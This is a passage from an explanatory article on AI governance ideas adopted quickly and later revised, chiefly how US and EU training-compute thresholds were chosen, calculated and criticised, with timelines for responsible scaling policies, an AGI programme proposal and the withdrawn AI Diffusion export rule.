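# AI governance ideas that were adopted quickly and later contested or revised

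## What it means for an AI governance idea to be adopted quickly and then revised

AI governance is the laws, company policies, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Since 2023, governments and developers have very quickly adopted several ideas from research by think tanks, universities and AI companies. Four of those ideas were soon contested or revised. The first is the compute threshold, a rule that singles out AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. The second is the responsible scaling policy, in which a developer publishes the conditions under which it would stop building or releasing more powerful models. The third is a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks. A commission that advises the US Congress called for this project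 in 2024. The fourth is the AI Diffusion rule, a set of export controls on AI chips that the US government issued in January 2025 and withdrew that May.

Critics who read a reversal as proof of poor research assume that adoption was a sign of good research. The assumption is common because data on outcomes, the usual test of a policy, is mostly missing. An expert study described in *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) found that developers and governments put far more effort into testing AI models before release than into monitoring them afterwards, so there is little empirical basis for knowing whether the tests work. This evidence gap is even wider for catastrophes that have not happened. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, draws the sceptical conclusion that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand what risk AI adds to that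 of other computer systems (quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025).

### Uptake as a stand-in for quality

Institutions tend to measure the uptake of their ideas when they cannot measure the outcomes. The *Annual Report 2023* of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, notes that experts testifying to the US House and Senate had cited a paper its researchers helped write. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), then the institute's largest funder, listed its grantees' contributions to the 2023 US executive order on AI among the signs of its own impact.

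Scholars of citation use a similar measure. *Which kind of research papers influence policymaking* (2025) treats a citation in a policy document as a strong indicator of a paper's effect on society, and reports that papers academics cite heavily also appear more often in policy documents. But the link between such citations and quality is inconsistent. *Overton* (2022), an analysis of a large database of policy documents, found that citations correlated with peer-review scores for impact in the UK's 2014 research assessment in only some disciplines. Officials may also look for references after they have decided on a policy. *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents* (2025) describes a study by Zardo and Collie of injury-compensation policies in Victoria, Australia, which found that every reference served to support the policy and that the drafters made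 minimal use of the research evidence.

*GPS-Bench* (2026) goes further and argues that technical merit does not decide adoption at all, and that a measure passes when it addresses an existing public worry, such as deepfakes, at low cost to industry. The argument rests on a simulation of companies, citizens and governments that is meant for exploring scenarios, not for prediction. It also concerns the passage of laws, whereas most of the adoptions discussed here needed no legislative vote. A simpler explanation for the speed of adoption in 2023 is that leaders wanted to act and had few proposals to choose from. GovAI's director wrote in the institute's report for that year that "concrete policy proposals are in short supply".

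Even a well-argued idea that wins adoption may turn out to do harm. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* calls this problem "sign uncertainty". The funder often could not tell whether reaching a policy goal would be good or bad in the long run. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or might raise it by favouring AI development in countries with lower safety standards. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units. If there is also a 20% chance of 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, but someone who counts only adoptions would rate the two grants the same because each still has a 40% chance of success.

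### Training compute, frontier models and capability evaluations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Most are floating-point operations, or FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which runs at 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, 10,000 chips would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and about a year to reach 10^26, the threshold in the US executive order. Real training runs take longer because chips seldom work at their full rated speed.

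Regulators took an interest in training compute because it roughly tracks capability. Experiments have established "scaling laws", by which more training compute regularly lowers a model's prediction error, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. Developers can also estimate the compute before training starts. Heim and Koessler nevertheless call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, and recommend it only as a first filter for finding models that deserve closer scrutiny. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. They estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, and at that rate the largest runs cover the tenfold gap between the EU and US thresholds in about 20 months. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute produces, also keeps rising.

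A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) added danger to the definition, using the term for highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, such as letting a non-expert design and make a biological weapon. The definition includes "could" because Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to take precautions before anyone knew whether a particular model had such abilities.

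Developers run capability evaluations to test whether a model can do a specified dangerous thing. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published by METR, which runs such tests and was then called ARC Evals, gives the examples of helping to develop bioweapons and of "autonomous replication and adaptation", the capacity of an AI agent to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. A responsible scaling policy sets out what the developer must do in response to the results. If a model could help to build bioweapons, its developer must secure it against theft and block that use, or else hold it back. METR warned that the science behind the tests was very new, and that a useful test has to catch early signs of danger without constantly raising false alarms.

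### Adoption, contestation and revision

An idea is adopted when it enters a law, an official recommendation or a company's published policy. An adopted idea is contested when someone publishes disagreement with it, whether or not anything changes as a result. It is revised when the adopted text itself is amended, loosened, repealed or replaced. An idea can be fiercely contested without ever being revised, and it can also be dropped after a change of government even though few people dispute its merits.

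Adopted ideas differ in how binding they are and who can undo them. The EU AI Act is binding law, and changing most of it requires new EU legislation. But the Act lets the European Commission amend the compute threshold through a delegated act, a secondary measure that requires no new law. The AI Diffusion rule also had the force of law, but the government agency that issued it could withdraw it. A US executive order directs federal agencies until the president or a later one revokes it. A responsible scaling policy is voluntary, so the company that wrote it can rewrite it. An advisory body's recommendation binds nobody, so Congress can ignore it.

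### A timeline of the four cases

| Idea | First public proposal | Adoption | Time from proposal | First major revision | Time from adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold, US | July 2023 | October 2023, executive order | 3 months | January 2025, order revoked | 15 months |
| Compute threshold, EU | July 2023 | August 2024, law in force | 13 months | Figure unchanged in February 2026 | None after 18 months |
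| Responsible scaling policy | 26 September 2023 | 19 September 2023, Anthropic's company policy | Adopted a week earlier | October 2024, second version; February 2026, pledge to pause dropped | 13 months; 29 months |
| Manhattan Project for AGI | Earlier in 2024 | 19 November 2024, advisory recommendation | Some months | None; Congress did not set up the programme | Not applicable |
| AI Diffusion rule | 10 January 2025 | 15 January 2025, agency regulation | 5 days | 13 May 2025, rescission announced | 4 months |

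The interval between proposal and adoption depends on what counts as the first proposal, and a short interval does not show that the proposal caused the adoption. For compute thresholds, the starting point is the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which suggested "some very large amount of computational resources" as an initial way to identify frontier models. Its appendix on regulatory definitions gave 10^26 FLOP as an example threshold, the same figure that appeared in the US order three months later. Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance 2025* (2026) records that the US order's disclosure duties for models above 10^26 operations ended when the order was revoked, while the EU kept its threshold of 10^25.

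The first responsible scaling policy from a company was published before the general proposal for such policies. AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?* names Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as the first company to publish one, and a copy of the announcement on Longterm Wiki is dated 19 September 2023. METR published its general proposal a week later. It had already been consulting several parties, so the idea had been discussed privately for an unknown length of time.

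The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an AGI programme. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations to Congress. The proposal was contested the same day, when The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for it "threadbare".

The Diffusion rule was an interim final rule, which an agency can adopt without first publishing a draft for comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs export controls within the US Department of Commerce, released the text for public inspection on 10 January 2025. The bureau says it issued the rule on 15 January, while the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) gives 13 January as the publication date. Companies had until 15 May to comply. The department announced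 the rescission two days before that deadline (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). According to Morrison Foerster, the bureau immediately told its officials not to enforce the rule and left the formal notice for later.

### Five reasons for revising an adopted idea

Some researchers expect their ideas to be revised, and the revisions they predicted don't count against their research. METR expected developers to draft policies, outsiders to criticise them and better versions to follow. It edited its own proposal a month after publication, when readers worried that it presented voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to lower compute thresholds as efficiency improves, or to raise them if models above the thresholds prove harmless.

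An idea may also be revised because it rests on a factual premise that proves false, such as a mistaken belief about what a rival country is doing. Of the reasons for revision, this one bears most directly on the quality of research, because establishing such premises is the researcher's job. But the fault is serious only if somebody could have found the error with the evidence available at the time.

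A rule that was sound when officials wrote it can become outdated as technology changes. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in the main training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and, in the largest language-model case they knew of, about 14%. That advice holds only as long as developers keep training models the same way. The Takshashila Institution had predicted that thresholds would become less relevant as smaller models became more efficient and developers relied more on inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers. It later judged the prediction partially accurate. Such a change counts against the research to the extent that its authors could have foreseen it and gave no warning.

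Governments and political moods also change, for reasons that have little to do with research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a 2025 US order that rescinded earlier AI directives in order to promote innovation and remove regulatory barriers. The mood had begun to turn before that. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025), writing as head of Open Philanthropy, saw less appetite for AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023, citing, for example, the California governor's veto of a bill that would have required risk assessments.

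Lastly, the adopter may find that keeping the idea puts it at too great a disadvantage, usually because competitors have made no similar promise. Such a revision doesn't affect the claims about risk, but it does bear on any claim that companies would keep their word under pressure. METR had warned that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, and it suggested a clause that would let a company continue scaling in that situation if it openly admitted that doing so was no longer safe.

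Several of these reasons often apply at once, and the one an official or company gives in public may not be the deciding one. A new administration can cite a technical flaw in a rule it would have repealed anyway, and a company under commercial pressure can point to real progress in the science of evaluation.

### Four questions for each case

Separating these reasons takes some detail about each history, and four questions bring out most of it.

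1. What research existed when the idea was adopted?
2. Which weaknesses had people already stated?
3. Who revised the idea, and why?
4. Could better research have prevented the revision?

The research available when an idea is adopted limits what officials could have known about it. Little research existed on compute thresholds. In 2024, after the US order had taken effect, Heim and Koessler could cite only four works that discussed compute as a point of control and suggested such thresholds. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* counts the first major report on the benefits and limits of computing hardware as a governance tool among that year's publications.

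Objections raised before an idea is adopted help divide responsibility between the researchers who proposed it and the people who used it. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that their definition of a frontier model was not precise enough for regulation, and that choosing its scope would take more analysis and a wider range of people. If a legislature writes a rough definition into law despite such a warning, it has chosen to accept the imprecision. Researchers bear more of the blame if they gave no warning of a flaw that others could see.

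Knowing who revised an idea helps in judging the stated reason for the revision. A president who revokes a predecessor's order and a company that rewrites its own policy both have motives apart from the merits of the idea, so their objections are more credible if people without those motives raised them earlier. It is harder to tell whether better research could have prevented the revision, because that requires guessing what would have happened. More careful sourcing might have exposed a false premise before adoption, but it would probably not have stopped a new president from revoking the order.

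## How training-compute thresholds entered US and EU rules in 2023 and 2024

Compute thresholds entered US and EU policy within six weeks of each other. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December. Both texts use training compute to identify the AI models that need the most attention, but the EU threshold is a tenth of the US one and triggers heavier duties. Most of the research on how such thresholds should work appeared after both dates.

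### The case for compute as a filter

A regulator that wants to check powerful models before release must first decide which models to check. In an appendix to their July 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues noted that developers need to know before training starts whether the law will apply to a planned model, but no rigorous method can tell at that stage whether the model will have dangerous capabilities. They therefore suggested that a legal definition could rest on a model's inputs, such as data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the easiest of these to express as a single number.

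A year later, Heim and Koessler argued in detail that training compute indicates risk. They started from the scaling laws, which link more compute to more capable models, and added that a more capable model can do more damage because people can misuse it for more dangerous purposes and because more people depend on it when it fails.

The links from compute to capability and from capability to harm are both loose. Anderljung and colleagues had already warned that a model's prediction error was an unreliable guide to its performance on any particular task, and that larger models did worse on some tasks. Heim and Koessler added that harm depends heavily on conditions outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions handle attacks and emergencies. They defended compute as a filter mainly because better measures of risk are much harder to obtain.

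The practical advantages of compute thresholds are easier to defend than their link to risk. A developer can easily calculate training compute from the model's design or from records of hardware use, whereas capability tests measure many different things and soon go out of date. Because developers can estimate compute in advance, a regulator can require protection against theft during training, when test results would come too late.

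Outsiders can also check the figure. Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which can measure how much computation a customer has used without seeing the model's design or training data. To check capabilities, outsiders may need access to the model itself.

Finally, a developer can't easily get under a compute threshold without weakening its model. With a given design and training algorithm, less compute produces a less capable model, whereas a company might lower its model's score on a particular test without making the model less useful. Better algorithms do let developers achieve the same capability with less compute, which Heim and Koessler classed as ordinary progress rather than evasion. That distinction matters for judging a company's conduct, but in both cases capable models end up below the threshold.

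A high threshold also spares small companies and universities, because reaching it is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. They assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they called optimistic, and left out the cost of staff and earlier experiments. Anderljung and colleagues had estimated in 2023 that 10^26 operations would cost close to $100 million or more.

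EU law already contained filters of this kind. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create. Regulators can use the number of users to decide which platforms to examine, though a high number doesn't show that a platform is harmful. Heim and Koessler wanted compute thresholds to work the same way, with most safeguards depending on tests of the model itself. They also proposed that, other things being equal, stricter duties should have higher thresholds.

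### Research before and after adoption

Little of this argument was in print when the US order appeared. Researchers had measured the growth of training compute since at least 2022, but their measurements didn't show that a law should use it. Of the four works that Heim and Koessler cite for compute thresholds, two date from 2023. One is the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. The other, by Egan and Heim, is about "know your customer" checks, which would require large cloud companies to verify who is using their chips.

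Anderljung and colleagues treated the threshold as one option among several. They made no definite recommendation and wrote that none of the approaches seemed fully satisfying. One alternative was to regulate any model expected to outperform the most capable model already shown to be safe. That definition would keep up with progress automatically, but a regulator would have to judge whether a new algorithm or dataset made a planned model riskier, using information that is sensitive and hard to interpret.

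The paper also identified two ways a compute threshold could fail. First, algorithms improve, so models below a fixed threshold become more likely to be dangerous over time. A formula tied to new models' test results could lower the threshold, much as US law adjusts some dollar amounts for inflation. Second, if a developer releases a model for anyone to download, somebody else could train it further and take its total compute past the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested some minimal requirements for releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute.

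Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among the paper's 24 authors, so some of the companies that faced regulation helped develop the idea. The paper treated model reporting as one part of a larger scheme with safety standards and enforcement, possibly including licences. The US order adopted the reporting and asked an agency to write guidelines, while the EU went further and made safety duties binding.

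The other two works that Heim and Koessler cited for thresholds, by Sastry and colleagues and by Heim and colleagues, came out in 2024. They referred readers to Anderljung and colleagues, Sastry and colleagues, and a then-forthcoming paper by Pistillo and colleagues for a discussion of the whole chain from compute to risk. Only the paper by Anderljung and colleagues existed when officials chose the US and EU figures. Heim and Koessler called the literature "relatively scarce" and saw an urgent need for more, given how much regulators already relied on thresholds.

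Heim and Koessler concluded that both the US executive order and the EU AI Act mostly used compute in the way they recommended. Their analysis of the two texts is useful, but it is weak independent support for compute thresholds because both worked at GovAI, as did Anderljung and three of his co-authors.

### Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) contains its reporting rules, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", its term for a powerful general-purpose model with possible security risks.

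A company had to report on three matters:

- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected the training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone needs in order to run it, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make the model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

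The US National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on certain dangers, including a model's ability to make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, influence events, or copy itself.

Section 4.2 didn't require companies to obtain permission or to stop training. It also didn't directly order red-team tests, but Heim and Koessler expected the reporting duty to push companies into running them, since a company with no results to report would look irresponsible.

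The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and computing clusters had to be reported, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update the definition regularly. Until the department set its definition, a default rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations prevented developers from avoiding the rule by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic.

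A much lower default of 10^23 operations applied to models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that much computation costs about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. They were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense for these models, because researchers had not firmly established scaling laws for specialised biological tools, and data quality matters much more for these tools than for general-purpose models.

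Under the third default, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The rule covered clusters that were housed in a single data centre, had network connections of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Building one would have taken roughly 320,000 of the Nvidia A100 chips that Heim and Koessler used as their example. From these reports, the government would learn where someone could train a very large model, whether or not anyone had announced one.

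The order also used the 10^26 and 10^20 figures together in a provision on foreign customers. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreigners who used their services to train large models that could assist cyberattacks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order was rescinded on 20 January 2025.

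### The EU AI Act

The AI Act uses compute to help identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to European Commission guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025), these are risks specific to the most advanced models that can have a significant impact on the EU market. Article 51 puts a model in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

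The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission's consolidated version of July 2026, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, still contains this presumption. A provider (the company that offers the model) can try to rebut it by arguing that the model poses no systemic risk despite the compute.

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* compares this procedure with the EU's Digital Markets Act, which lets large technology companies contest their designation as "gatekeepers". The analysis, based on a leaked draft from the day before the political agreement, suggests that lawmakers may have allowed challenges under the AI Act because so little was known about the systemic risks of highly capable models.

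The Commission can also place a model in the category when its compute is below the threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider, which, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, begin with these four:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values that the model learns in training;
- the quality or size of the training data;
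- the amount of training compute, which the Commission may infer from the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images.

The European Commission's grounds for designation also include capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. Some of these reflect a model's influence better than compute does, but the number of users, for example, is known only after release.

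A provider whose model meets the threshold, or will meet it, must notify the Commission within two weeks. Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These duties add to those for all general-purpose models, which include technical documentation and a copyright policy. Codes of practice provide the details, and a provider that follows an approved code is presumed to comply with the law.

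The EU attached binding safety duties to a lower threshold (10^25 operations) than the one the US set for reporting duties (10^26). This fits poorly with Heim and Koessler's principle that stricter rules should have higher thresholds. They thought the codes of practice could reduce the problem by making the required safeguards depend on each model's evaluation results.

The Act allows its compute threshold to change. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, describes it as an "initial threshold" that should change with algorithms and hardware and be supplemented by tests of capability (text published by Mishcon de Reya). Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold by delegated act when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The article sets no timetable and leaves the Commission to judge when an amendment is necessary. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold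 a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Neither the Act nor the US order adopted the automatic formula that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested.

### Where the two numbers came from

Section 4.2 of the US order does not explain its choice of 10^26, 10^23 and 10^20. The general threshold, 10^26, matches the example in Anderljung and colleagues' appendix, and the three-month interval between the paper and the order makes some influence plausible. But officials could have reached 10^26 without the paper. The largest known models of the period were trained with somewhere above 10^25 operations, so 10^26 was the next power of ten for a rule meant to cover only future models.

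Even if the figure did come from the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, they didn't derive it. They introduced it with the words "for example" and gave general reasons for having a threshold, but didn't calculate how much compute would produce a particular dangerous ability. They could hardly have done so, because they thought no general-purpose model yet had such abilities. To reassure small developers, they also suggested that models below 10^26 could be exempt. They were fairly confident that such models posed little danger, and they expected any definition to cover some harmless models as well.

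That paper gives even less support for the biological threshold. Anderljung and colleagues excluded specialised models, even potentially dangerous ones, from their definition of frontier AI and thought more targeted regulation might suit them better. The order nevertheless covered general-purpose and biological models in the same sentence and measured both by training compute.

More is known about how the EU chose its number, though only in outline. The Act had been under discussion since 2021 without any compute threshold. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for all foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. The idea of using compute to single out the most capable models came late, during closed negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* cites an account by The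 Future Society, a non-profit, that the figures under discussion ranged from 10^21 to 10^26.

The top of that range is 100,000 times the bottom. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a developer would have crossed the lower threshold with about $700 of computation and the upper one with about $70 million. Such a wide range suggests that the negotiators had not yet decided whether the rule should cover thousands of developers or a few large companies.

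According to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, the Commission told journalists after the agreement that it had picked 10^25 to capture the frontier models of the time. It also claimed that lawmakers had not discussed whether the threshold would cover particular models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. These statements are hard to reconcile, because setting a threshold to capture frontier models requires some estimate of the compute used to train them. Somebody probably made that estimate outside the formal negotiations, but the Commission's explanation doesn't include it.

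*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* also traces the EU threshold to research. It credits the "Center for AI Governance", apparently GovAI, with the suggestion to regulate by compute, but cites a study of compute trends for this. It quotes the passage on 10^26 by Anderljung and colleagues and says the Act adopts their "simple" approach. The method is the same, but the analysis points out that the Act refers to "high-impact capabilities" where their paper refers to "sufficiently dangerous" ones, and that nobody had explained how the Act's lower threshold related to either.

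Neither Article 51 nor these accounts derive the 10^25 threshold from a level of risk. The available explanation concerns which models the threshold should cover. That is a reasonable way to choose a filter, but it does not establish whether those models were dangerous enough to justify the duties. RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* describes the exact standards for identifying risk as "inchoate" on both sides of the Atlantic.

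### Estimating a model's training compute

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of data used to train it can estimate on which side of a threshold it falls. The usual approximation for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the words or parts of words in the training data. The factor of 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. It takes part in about four more when the training algorithm works out how to correct the error. For designs that use only some of their parameters on each token, N is the number in use.

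A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the US one. The EU would presume that the model posed systemic risk, but its developer would not have had to report it under the general US threshold. To reach 10^26, the developer would have to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

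The following table compares the amounts. The times assume 10,000 A100 chips running at their full rated speed, and the costs use Heim and Koessler's prices.

| Training compute | What it represents | Time on 10,000 chips | Cost of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | US threshold for biological models | 9 hours | $70,000 |
| 10^25 | EU threshold | 5 weeks | $7 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | The example above | 20 weeks | $27 million |
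| 10^26 | General US threshold | 1 year | $70 million |

Small errors in the estimate make no difference for the model in this example. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that there was no standard way to measure compute, but thought the exact method mattered little while the compute used for the largest models was growing so quickly. The method matters more for a model close to a threshold. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. If its developer then used another 14% on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular uses, the total would rise to about 1.03 × 10^25, just above it.

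The US and EU rules differ on whether that extra computation counts. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) finds that the US order left the question open. The EU Act counts the "cumulative" amount, and Recital 111 includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data if these happen before release and are meant to improve the model.

Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the main training run, and they gave two further reasons against this broader method. Scaling laws describe only that run, and developers repeat fine-tuning so often that measuring every version would be a burden. But according to estimates they cited, improvements made after the main run can raise a model's capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The EU method counts the compute spent on those improvements, so it can't account for gains that require very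 little compute. Heim and Koessler proposed allowing for such gains by setting the threshold lower, perhaps by a factor of ten.

### How many models the thresholds covered

The general US threshold covered no known model when the order took effect. As late as July 2024, Heim and Koessler found no official report of a model trained with 10^26 operations. The order could still affect companies immediately because it also required them to report planned training. Heim and Koessler saw this as a deliberate choice to watch for models beyond the existing frontier, where unexpected abilities were most likely. They also cited an estimate that one existing model had crossed the biological threshold by July 2024.

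The EU threshold covered existing models from the beginning. In July 2024, a month before the Act entered into force, Inflection AI's Inflection-2 was the one model available in the EU that had officially been reported above 10^25 operations. Outside estimates also placed GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above the threshold, and Heim and Koessler thought there might be a handful more. These figures depend on what developers chose to disclose, and outsiders had to estimate the compute for most of the models. The Act's notification duty was meant to replace such estimates with the developers' own figures.

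## Objections to compute thresholds and what lawmakers changed

The first detailed case against compute thresholds appeared in July 2024, eight months after the US order and after EU lawmakers had finished the AI Act. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main reason was that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She also pointed out that neither the US nor the EU had justified the threshold it chose.

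Sara Hooker led Cohere's research lab at the time, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), published the same month, turned her essay into advice for policymakers. Cohere had a commercial interest in the subject because it develops the kind of language models that such rules could cover, and Hooker's examples of small models that beat larger ones include Cohere's Command R and Aya 23. The primer also overstated its case when it told policymakers that existing models were unlikely to meet the current thresholds. Inflection-2 already exceeded the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and Hooker herself expected the Act to affect a handful of models.

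Heim and Koessler answered Hooker in a revised version of their paper, which they had first published that May. They agreed that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but thought she had misunderstood the purpose of thresholds, which they saw only as a first filter. This reply fits the US order well, because the order mainly required reports, but it fits the EU Act less well, because crossing the Act's threshold normally brings binding safety duties.

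### Efficiency gains

If efficiency gains cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a capability that first took 10^25 operations would take 10^25 ÷ 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^23, three years later. A new model with that capability would then fall far below the EU threshold. Anderljung and colleagues described this problem before either government chose a threshold. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry and colleagues repeated the warning and expected progress in hardware and software to erode many forms of compute governance.

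Researchers disagree widely about how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models on one scale of capability and separates the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. Its central estimate is about a sixfold drop each year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute and estimates about a 60-fold drop. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

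*The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found published estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.1 to 300 a year. Its own best guess is a factor of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The table applies some of these rates to a capability that first took 10^25 operations.

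| Annual fall in compute needed | Source | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Epoch AI, low end | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | *The Closing Window*, low end | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 4.6 × 10^19 |

One Nvidia A100 chip at full speed could perform the last of these amounts in under two days. That is a reason to doubt that a rate of 60 could last for three years, whatever the rate was over the period MIRI measured. The estimates are weak because developers often don't publish their training compute and models soon reach the top scores on any one benchmark. Some estimates also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, one critic calculated that without this assumption, the true growth rate could be as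 much as nine times slower than a published estimate.

Efficiency gains may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits increase with compute: the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, the averages overstate how much new methods help developers with little compute. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the paper's estimates for real models rely on extrapolating across five more orders of magnitude.

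Hooker's evidence came from a public leaderboard of language models. In two years, the best score by a model with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77%, and Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. These comparisons show that size is a poor guide to performance, but training compute also depends on the amount of training data. It is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes more compute than a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. Her evidence is therefore weaker against a compute threshold than against a limit on model size.

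How much efficiency gains weaken a compute threshold depends on its purpose. Regulators who want to detect a dangerous ability when it first appears need to watch the largest training runs, and it matters less that smaller models catch up later. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds for this purpose, arguing that new risks will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. To control every model with a dangerous ability, however, regulators have to keep lowering the threshold. *The Closing Window* concludes that this approach would eventually fail, for example if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

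### Reinforcement learning, inference and distillation

Transformer's argument depends on the assumption that the most capable models are also the ones trained with the most compute. That assumption weakened in 2025, when Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning after the main training run. In this method, a model attempts many tasks, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to success.

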